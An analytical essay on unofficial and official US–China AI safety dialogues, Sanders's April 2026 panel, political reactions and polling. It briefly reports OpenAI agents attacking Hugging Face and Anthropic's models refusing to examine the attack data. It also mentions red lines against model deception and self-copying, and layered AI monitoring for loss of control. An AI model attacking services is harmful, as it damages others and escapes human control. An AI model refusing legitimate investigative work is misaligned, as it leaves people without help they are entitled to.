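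By 2026 the scientists were asking for measures that governments might plausibly accept. The Beijing red lines would have ruled out whole kinds of systems, while the London signatories concentrated on criminals and terrorists who might use AI for hacking or to make pathogens. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They also wanted governments and developers to jointly set thresholds for hacking ability. A model above the threshold would have to be tested before release, and its release might be delayed, under "a legal compact" rather than voluntary promises alone.

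A month later, Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Anthropic had announced Mythos ten days before the scientists met, and both they and Bessent were probably reacting to it, so their meeting may not have influenced him.

The signatories also predicted that within a year, attackers with minimal resources would gain some hacking abilities that only states had had before. By November, British officials were reporting more attacks with AI agents but no new kinds of attack. The prediction looks half right so far, with some months left before the year is up.

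### Quieter meetings

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security has relied much more on discretion. Shortly before the first official talks in 2024, Brookings explained that participants had kept a low profile partly to help the two governments gain enough confidence to deal with each other directly. Brookings (2026) attributed the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Both governments saw that AI could make a crisis escalate by accident, which was a reason to keep talking even when relations were bad. The participants could also take up new subjects before either government had a settled position. Conversations at that stage may have more effect than later ones, because an official with written instructions can do little except defend them.

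Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere held separate talks with experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization, hosted the talks, according to IndraStra's *Secret Diplomacy Unveiled* (2024). The Financial Times made them public in January 2024, though the governments already knew, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* noted.

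DailyAI reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent from the Geneva talks, while Google DeepMind received a briefing but didn't take part. Even if the participants had agreed on a safety measure, no major Chinese developer would have been present to carry it out. Tencent and Baidu did join a more ordinary project in September 2024. According to GZERO Media, they joined Ant Group, Microsoft, Google and Meta in announcing security standards for language models, covering problems such as data leaks and tampering.

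The visit by Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren from 22 to 28 April 2026 was smaller still. They went to Shanghai and then Beijing, and spoke at a forum in each city about the risk that AI becomes too autonomous for people to oversee and correct. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained how several layers of monitoring, some of them using AI, could supervise systems too complex for people to check alone. Kelly described how his institute wants to watch for early signs that people are losing control of an AI system, using a method borrowed from intelligence agencies, which watch for early signs of an attack.

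Kelly and colleagues had some of their most substantive conversations over meals and in side meetings, including some with officials. They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured talks. The three are not the best judges of their own trip's success, but the visit cost little and was meant only to find out whether more talks were worthwhile.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, Singapore brought together a much larger group, more than 100 people from 11 countries, to agree on research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) began with existing lists from laboratories, government institutes and academics, and was revised after several rounds of comments. The final version, dated 8 May 2025, covered how to assess risks, how to build systems that behave as intended, and how to control them once in use.

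People from 13 countries attended a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026. They added a fourth subject, society's ability to withstand AI accidents and misuse, because efforts at prevention had not been enough. They also wrote ten principles for managing AI agents, including that an agent should have only the access its task requires and that people should be able to interrupt it.

Developers were well represented this time in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, all writing as individuals. British, Japanese and South Korean government institutes, the EU's AI Office and a research academy under China's industry ministry also took part, but the list includes nobody from the American government.

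Agreeing on a list of research topics is fairly easy, since nobody has to stop doing anything. The text is explicitly "not a policy document". It also concedes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. More research won't provide those incentives, even if it is well coordinated.

### How a conversation might change policy

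Funders have trouble explaining what these dialogues achieve. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and has recommended funding the group that houses IDAIS, complained that public discussions of the dialogues' value are "often extremely fuzzy" and refer to "building trust" without explaining how that leads to results.

Exchanges between experts can help countries develop shared terms. In July 2026, Xi made his first known mention of losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that he may not mean what safety researchers mean by it, which is a model pursuing goals its makers never intended. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published a day before Xi's speech, pointed to a wider idea that includes preserving human judgment and power in general. Two governments could sign a statement about human control and discover in a crisis that they had promised different things.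 Experts who have spent days arguing over definitions are more likely to notice the difference beforehand.

Experts can also write drafts, which may help officials who have only weeks to prepare for a summit. The Venice signatories called for emergency agreements in 2024. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposed starting with designated contact points for AI emergencies, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel about three weeks later. The timing is weak evidence that experts influenced the agreement, because Bessent was proposing something similar and governments have used hotlines since the Cold War.

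Experts build personal contacts slowly. Elmgren was in Beijing in April 2026 and contributed to the Singapore meeting in May. Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Max Tegmark had all signed IDAIS statements before they spoke on Sanders's panel that April. In an emergency, it would help if an engineer on each side knew whom to call.

Finally, exchanges between experts give each side early signs of what the other fears. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who support official talks, arguing that they give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Unofficial talks can do the same, and China learns about the United States in return.

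### From proposal to official text

Human control of nuclear weapons is a good test of whether exchanges between experts work, because it has been the subject of a proposal, a dialogue and an official text. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group appointed to advise the American government, recommended affirming that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons and seeking similar commitments from Russia and China. The United States, Britain and France made the commitment in 2022. Meanwhile, the Brookings–Tsinghua group was discussing AI and national security with Chinese experts and preparing the ground for official talks. Those talks began in 2024 and, according to ChinaTalk, covered nuclear command and control. Biden and Xi affirmed the principle of human control in Lima that November.

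The sequence fits the theory of how expert talks become policy, but the causal evidence is weak. The commission described human control as existing American policy, so the idea didn't come from a dialogue with China. On the Chinese side, experts may have made the principle familiar and assured officials that it wasn't a trap. Yet the presidents already agreed on the substance. Unofficial talks probably did no more than make the statement happen sooner. A draft from the dialogue with the same wording as the Lima text would be much better evidence, as would a Chinese official's account of where the idea came from.

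The Beijing red lines more closely match a later government text. Two months after the scientists listed deception, self-copying and help with weapons, ministers in Seoul named the same dangers in their statement. Here too, the ministers could have taken the ideas from other sources. Testers in the United States had been checking models for the ability to copy themselves since 2023, and Bengio, who signed the red lines, also led the scientific report prepared for the Seoul summit. China, whose scientists had helped write the red lines, didn't sign the ministers' text.

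### What rivals can share

Talks between rivals could also do harm. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) warned that participants might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or reveal what their own side's systems can do.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, turned this worry into four tests for any joint research:

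- Could it make the world's most capable models more capable still?
- Could it help the rival catch up?
- Could it expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid?
- Could it give the rival an opening for sabotage?

They applied the tests to four areas of safety research and judged verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | What could go wrong | What is safer to share |
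|---|---|---|
| Verification, or checking claims about a system | Inspectors learn about chips and site security; a partner builds in a hidden way to fake compliance | Methods developed in the open, with rewards for finding flaws |
| Protocols, or written good practice | A government bends the rules to suit its own companies | Practices that both sides already know, such as a definition of an AI incident |
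| Infrastructure, or shared computers and software | A partner uses it to build stronger models or plants a back door | General software for running tests |
| Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do | Tests reveal secrets or show how to get more out of a model | Tests for bias and false statements; ways to make results more reliable |

Sharing evaluations is risky because the methods testers use to bring out a model's full ability can also improve the product. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems. Sharing protocols is less risky because they mostly contain what both sides already know.

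Bucknall and colleagues also cite a Cold War precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. A safeguard for a frontier model may be harder to separate from the model.

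The study bases these judgments on reasoning and doesn't measure how much knowledge would leak or how much each kind of cooperation would improve safety. Some of its contributors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes IDAIS, so they have an interest in finding topics that are safe to cooperate on. Still, the four tests are useful because a sceptic can apply them and reach a different answer. Applied to the official talks, they suggest that a common definition of an incident is the easier project, since it is a protocol. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent wants seems harder, since it falls under evaluations and its risk depends on which abilities the methods test.

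The information that might leak during a few days of talks also has to be compared with what researchers publish anyway. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author. A conference in Venice reveals little more if the participants discuss only published work, though a laboratory employee who described an unreleased model over dinner could reveal a lot.

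### Whose views the experts represent

Many of the Chinese participants are close to the state. Fu Ying, who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Two staff members of the industry ministry's research academy signed the Shanghai statement. An American who assumes such people are independent scientists may mistake a government position for a scientific finding.

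But if they do speak for the state, talking to them is an easy way to learn what it will accept, and they can take a foreign argument back to people with influence. The Americans aren't always detached either. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren weren't representing their government, but they wrote that they had gone to make "the American case" on loss of control.

Chinese participants have also signed statements that were inconvenient for Chinese companies. The London statement, which Yao and Zhang signed, says that delays before release are particularly important for open-weight models, which many Chinese companies publish. This is some evidence of the participants' independence, though officials in Beijing were already considering tighter limits on the best Chinese models.

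Self-selection is a bigger problem. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe are the most likely to attend meetings like the IDAIS one in Venice, so their agreement is weak evidence of opinion in either country. Bengio, Yao and Russell have signed all five IDAIS statements, and eight of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee had signed at least one. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that many people in China find the doomsday warnings remote and distinctly Western. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

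A small group of like-minded people can write a good draft or explain a technical danger well, but they are less useful as negotiators because they haven't had to settle the disagreements that divide their governments.

Signing a statement may change little about what a company does, as Zhipu AI shows. Zhipu's head, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice statement that September. The Venice statement, as Gardels reprints it, requires developers to show their national authorities that their systems won't cross the red lines. By late 2025 Zhipu had not published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. Bowman's employer, Anthropic, had a framework, but it had published the first version a year before he signed the Venice statement.

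Xiao, whose centre at Tsinghua takes part in these exchanges, thinks the main obstacles are now "less technical than political". Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise stressed the need for a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Xiao says American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. She wants safe venues, online or in third countries, where people can disagree openly without fearing that their attendance will make later travel harder or cause trouble for their employers. IDAIS has met twice in China and three times in Europe, but never in the United States.

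## How talks with China were received at home

Two Chinese experts spoke by video at a public meeting on AI safety in Washington in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, held the meeting at the Capitol on the evening of 29 April to discuss whether people could lose control of AI. The researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger attended in person. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined from China, where it was already 30 April, the date Chinese accounts give. The discussion lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), and Responsible Statecraft noted that the audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists.

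Two weeks later, Trump agreed to open official talks with China on much the same subject. Comparing American reactions to the panel and the talks gives some idea of whether domestic politics allows a leading power to join a shared standard.

### What the panel proposed

Most of the evening was about how serious the danger was. The proposals came near the end and were general. Xue wanted shared safety standards, "safe zones" where the two countries could cooperate despite their rivalry, and joint help for countries with little access to AI. Zeng saw no reason to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. He also said that he, Xue and Tegmark had backed a statement calling for a stop to superintelligence. Krueger wanted the American government to propose to China and other countries that they all stop together.

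Tegmark made the most detailed suggestion about American law. He wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before they sell a product, as drug and car companies must. He said that a sandwich shop can't sell sandwiches if a health inspector finds rats in its kitchen, but it could legally sell a superintelligence that its owner doesn't know how to control.

Nobody in Pekingnology's transcript suggests treaty terms, a body to enforce them, or a way for either country to check on the other.

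### The reaction

Much of the criticism, including Bessent's post about foreign nationals, came before the event. Fox News reported that Sanders was "drawing scrutiny for cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, an article for the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, Stoll reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning". Stoll also quoted Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, who said China was "desperate to use the left" to set America back.

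According to Pekingnology, The Washington Post's editorial board also criticized Sanders after the panel, in a piece headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". Butler presented Sanders as China's "useful AI idiot" in *Bernie the Dupe*, a newsletter from The Wall Street Journal's opinion section.

Sanders had answered Bessent and Andreessen a few hours before the panel began. He told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with leading Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). He was referring to Trump's planned trip to Beijing in May. This was a good reply to anyone who opposed any discussion of AI with China, but some critics were more worried about who the guests were or about Sanders's plans for American data centres, and he didn't address either concern.

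### The guests' official posts

The critics were right that both Chinese guests had official roles. Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, which the science ministry backs, and Zeng is a member. Stoll added that Tsinghua, Xue's university, works with the Chinese military and has links to hacking campaigns against the United States, though she didn't connect Xue himself to either.

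Bessent complained that foreigners would tell the United States how to regulate AI, but the Chinese guests did very little of that. Sanders asked them mainly about the risks and China's own rules, which Xue said still had "weaknesses and problems". Tegmark, who works in Massachusetts, gave much more advice on American regulation. But Xue proposed that scientists from both countries develop standards together, so Bessent was right that the panel wanted China to have some influence.

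The Washington Post wrote in its editorial that the two academics had "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". That overstates what they said. Xue listed UN bodies among the existing efforts, which he called fragmented, and Zeng mentioned that he had once briefed the Security Council.

The guests' positions may have mattered more for what the panel left out. When Sanders asked about protecting children, Xue mentioned new Chinese rules meant to ensure that online information is accurate and true, but nobody asked who decides what is true. AEI, a conservative think tank, published an article criticizing Sanders for including no advocates for democracy or privacy. The criticism was fair, since nobody on the panel raised Chinese censorship or surveillance. Sanders could have asked about them, though someone who chairs a government committee might not have answered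 frankly.

### The data-centre bill

In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed an immediate ban on building or upgrading AI data centres, to last until Congress passed broader rules. Even some Democrats disliked it, including Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who called it "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge, Fox News reported.

Warner's point is a strong argument against the bill, which would stop construction only in the United States, but a poor one against the panel, where nobody discussed the bill. Sanders mentioned opposition to data centres once, in passing, as a sign that the public was paying attention. The panellists wanted both countries to be careful together, which would remove much of Warner's reason to object. But Sanders had campaigned for both the bill and cooperation with China in the same spring, which made the two easy to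 confuse.

The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* went further, alleging that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centres through Sanders. Neither Chinese guest on the panel mentioned data centres. The panel provides no evidence of such a campaign, though a hidden one could exist.

### Cooperation with a rival

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, another conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI. He agreed that Americans should ask about child safety and lost jobs, but he didn't want them to "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party". Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, complained that China was shutting American companies out of its AI industry while Sanders offered it "a seat at the table".

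These objections aren't specific to Sanders or his guests. If the objections are right, they apply even more to official talks, in which the Chinese government itself takes part. On the panel, Tegmark partly answered them by arguing that countries can cooperate without trust when they fear the same disaster. But the panel didn't explain how the United States would know whether China was keeping its word.

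### Congress and think tanks after May

On 11 May, before Trump reached Beijing, Sanders welcomed the official talks. His office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* lists his goals for them: shared red lines drawn up by scientists, safe and effective models, and progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. Trump and Xi agreed to much less. Bessent still called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, less than three weeks after he had attacked the panel.

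Republican language about China stayed as hostile as before. On 25 June, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that "America is the superhero" and China the "supervillain", and compared AI to the spider that turned Peter Parker into Spider-Man. At the same event, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana called the competition "a moral race". They were there to discuss export controls, and the article republished by the Office of Senator Banks doesn't quote either of them criticizing Trump's talks with China.

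Conservative think tanks were divided. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejected arms control for AI altogether. Harding of the Heritage Foundation distrusted guardrails that nobody could verify, but he didn't object to talking. He wanted Americans to judge the September summit by whether China kept its earlier promises.

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, is one of the former officials who support the talks. Chow reported that she called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" because without it Americans would struggle to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. That argument might persuade hawks in Washington, but it would also give Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

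The Democrats' position changed the most. In April, Responsible Statecraft called Sanders the only prominent politician asking for serious international cooperation on the danger from AI. On 18 September, a group of House Democrats, including Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera, called for sustained dialogue with China on AI safety. Five days later, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen asked Trump to seek a formal agreement and to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

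Their letter covered testing, monitoring, human control and technical means of verification, which the April panel had left out. In the text published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, the senators also predicted that any guardrails the two countries developed would "serve as a standard for how the technology is used worldwide". Bessent had warned against something similar in April. The 17 senators who signed were well under half of the Senate's Democrats, and no Republican joined them.

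Democrats were also accusing Trump of being too soft on China. On the day of the letter, their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said at a news conference that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that he was pressing for votes on bills to tighten chip controls. Elizabeth Warren spoke beside him and had signed Van Hollen's letter. Her positions are compatible, since a country can want a safety agreement with a rival and still refuse to sell it chips.

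Both parties support the chip bills. In March a House committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a version of one bill, which would require location tracking on advanced chips. As of 3 December, two weeks after the Shenzhen summit, Congress was still weighing stricter controls, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

Reactions to the September summit as a whole were more partisan. Steve Daines, a Republican senator, praised Trump and Xi for working together constructively, while the Democrat Ron Wyden accused Trump of "giving away the store", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). Wyden's complaints were about farm purchases and rare minerals, not the AI dialogue. Members of Congress have so far said little publicly about November's understanding on military AI.

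On 3 September, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, which Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described as a first for a prominent American politician. He also wrote an opinion piece for Fox News urging Trump and Xi to agree on an international pause. The Daily Wire had accused him in April of partnering with China. It now attacked him on different grounds in *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, which praised GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that researchers had used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face after Anthropic's models refused to examine the data.

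### What voters told pollsters

Several polls come close to asking whether Americans would accept an AI safety agreement with China. Swartz reported one by the polling company Change Research in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The others are AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and a broader foreign policy survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs.

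| Pollster | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | 2,702 registered voters, 3–7 April 2026 | Stricter AI rules, even if that could give China the lead? | A majority said yes; Republicans were less keen, but more of them favoured rules than opposed them |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation? | 78% chose standards, 8% no regulation |
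| Pew | 3,488 adults, 22–28 June 2026 | How important is it that the United States leads the world in developing AI? | 43% said extremely or very important (54% of Republicans, 34% of Democrats) |
| Chicago Council | American public, 18–30 July 2025 | Should the United States pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China? | 53% said yes, up from 40% in 2024 (66% of Democrats) |

The Chicago Council's question isn't about AI, and people who favour cooperation in general may not want it for a sensitive technology. A survey by American Compass, a conservative think tank, found most Americans sceptical of sharing technology with China. The AI Policy Institute's poll included a "no regulation" option that placed all responsibility on users, which few people would choose. It found that Democrats were more supportive of international coordination and that Republicans were more supportive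 of export controls, by 72% to 61%.

Change Research's question is the most useful, because it included the main argument against regulation. A majority chose stricter rules at home even if China might pull ahead. Voters should find an agreement that also bound China easier to accept, unless they expect China to cheat. But in an earlier Change Research poll, from March 2025, majorities supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down. Voters seem to want both safety and the lead, but to choose safety if they can't have both.

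Many Americans also disagree with their government about which country leads in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, and only 12% thought the United States was. Bessent says China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead, an explanation that will make little sense to people who think China is ahead.

These results suggest that voters would give a president some room to negotiate. They don't show that voters would reward one for doing so, because people who tell a pollster they favour a policy may base their vote on other issues.

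### Reception in China

The Chinese account of Sanders's panel was much warmer. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, called the event a "joint warning" and a "rare alignment", and didn't mention the American criticism. It also credited Xue, who heads the institute, with proposing mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk. Those proposals go further than the transcript, in which he spoke of developing standards, technology and protocols together. The article left out his remark about the weaknesses of China's rules, though the institute kept it in a separate text of his answers.

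Chinese officials and state media prepared the public for official talks before Trump arrived in May. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China, reports that Ambassador Xie Feng called for a "race to the top" on safety and that the official newspaper People's Daily described AI risk as a challenge the two countries share. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had already called in January for the official talks to be revived.

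Experts mostly supported the dialogue but wanted different things from it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposed extending the Lima statement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective AI governance. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University disagreed with this view and warned against "a closed club of a few technological powers".

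Cai also explained most clearly why Chinese experts are suspicious. She rejected rules defined by the United States alone, and said that AI security should not become an excuse to treat civilian AI, open-source models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers as security threats. The United States has already restricted chips in the name of security, so she has reason to expect that a safety agreement would lead to similar restrictions. The chip bills that Congress was considering during Xi's visit would have strengthened that suspicion. Earlier in the year, China's government had said that such measures would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order", Roll Call reported.

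It's hard to tell how widely Chinese people share either the support or the suspicion. Xi had endorsed the talks, and few Chinese commentators would attack his policy as openly as Schumer attacked Trump's. Some officials may dislike the dialogue without saying so in public. The lack of visible opposition in China is therefore weaker evidence of support than it would be in the United States.

Reports of travel restrictions are a more practical concern, although they aren't specifically about AI safety researchers. Harrigan wrote that China had barred the founders of Manus, an AI startup, from leaving the country while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta. The founders had already moved to Singapore. Harding writes that China detained Min Zin, an American who studies Southeast Asia, soon after the May summit, while he was attending an academic conference at the Chinese government's invitation.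 In August the State Department declared him wrongfully detained. After reading such reports, an American AI researcher might reasonably hesitate to accept an invitation to Beijing, and a Chinese researcher with valuable knowledge might wonder whether they could still leave the country.

### Does it matter who proposes the talks?

Bessent's behaviour is the best evidence that the reception depended on who was talking to China. In April he objected to Sanders discussing AI safety with two Chinese academics, but by September he was discussing it with a Chinese vice premier himself. Republicans who objected to Sanders's panel mostly didn't criticise Trump's talks. Trump was also harder to accuse of weakness because his government was restricting China's access to computing power. Brendan Steinhauser, whose group Alliance for Secure AI tries to win conservatives over to AI safety, argued along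 similar lines in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), saying that the government must talk to China "from a position of strength".

But the two proposals also differed in content. Sanders wanted to slow AI down, while Bessent at first wanted to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, which burdens American companies much less. Events could also have changed people's minds. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and by September it was harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction. A pollster could separate these explanations by describing the same agreement to everyone, but telling half that Trump proposed it and half that Sanders did. It is reasonable to think that the proposer matters, but estimating how much would require such a test.

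A single case provides more direct evidence that a change of government can end a dialogue. The Geneva talks of May 2024 lapsed when Trump replaced Biden, and officials didn't hold another formal dialogue on AI until September 2026, 28 months after the first round. The Democrats' September letters suggest that some of them would want to continue Trump's version. Republicans might be more critical of the same talks under a Democratic president. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the dialogue has no treaty or permanent staff to keep it going after that.
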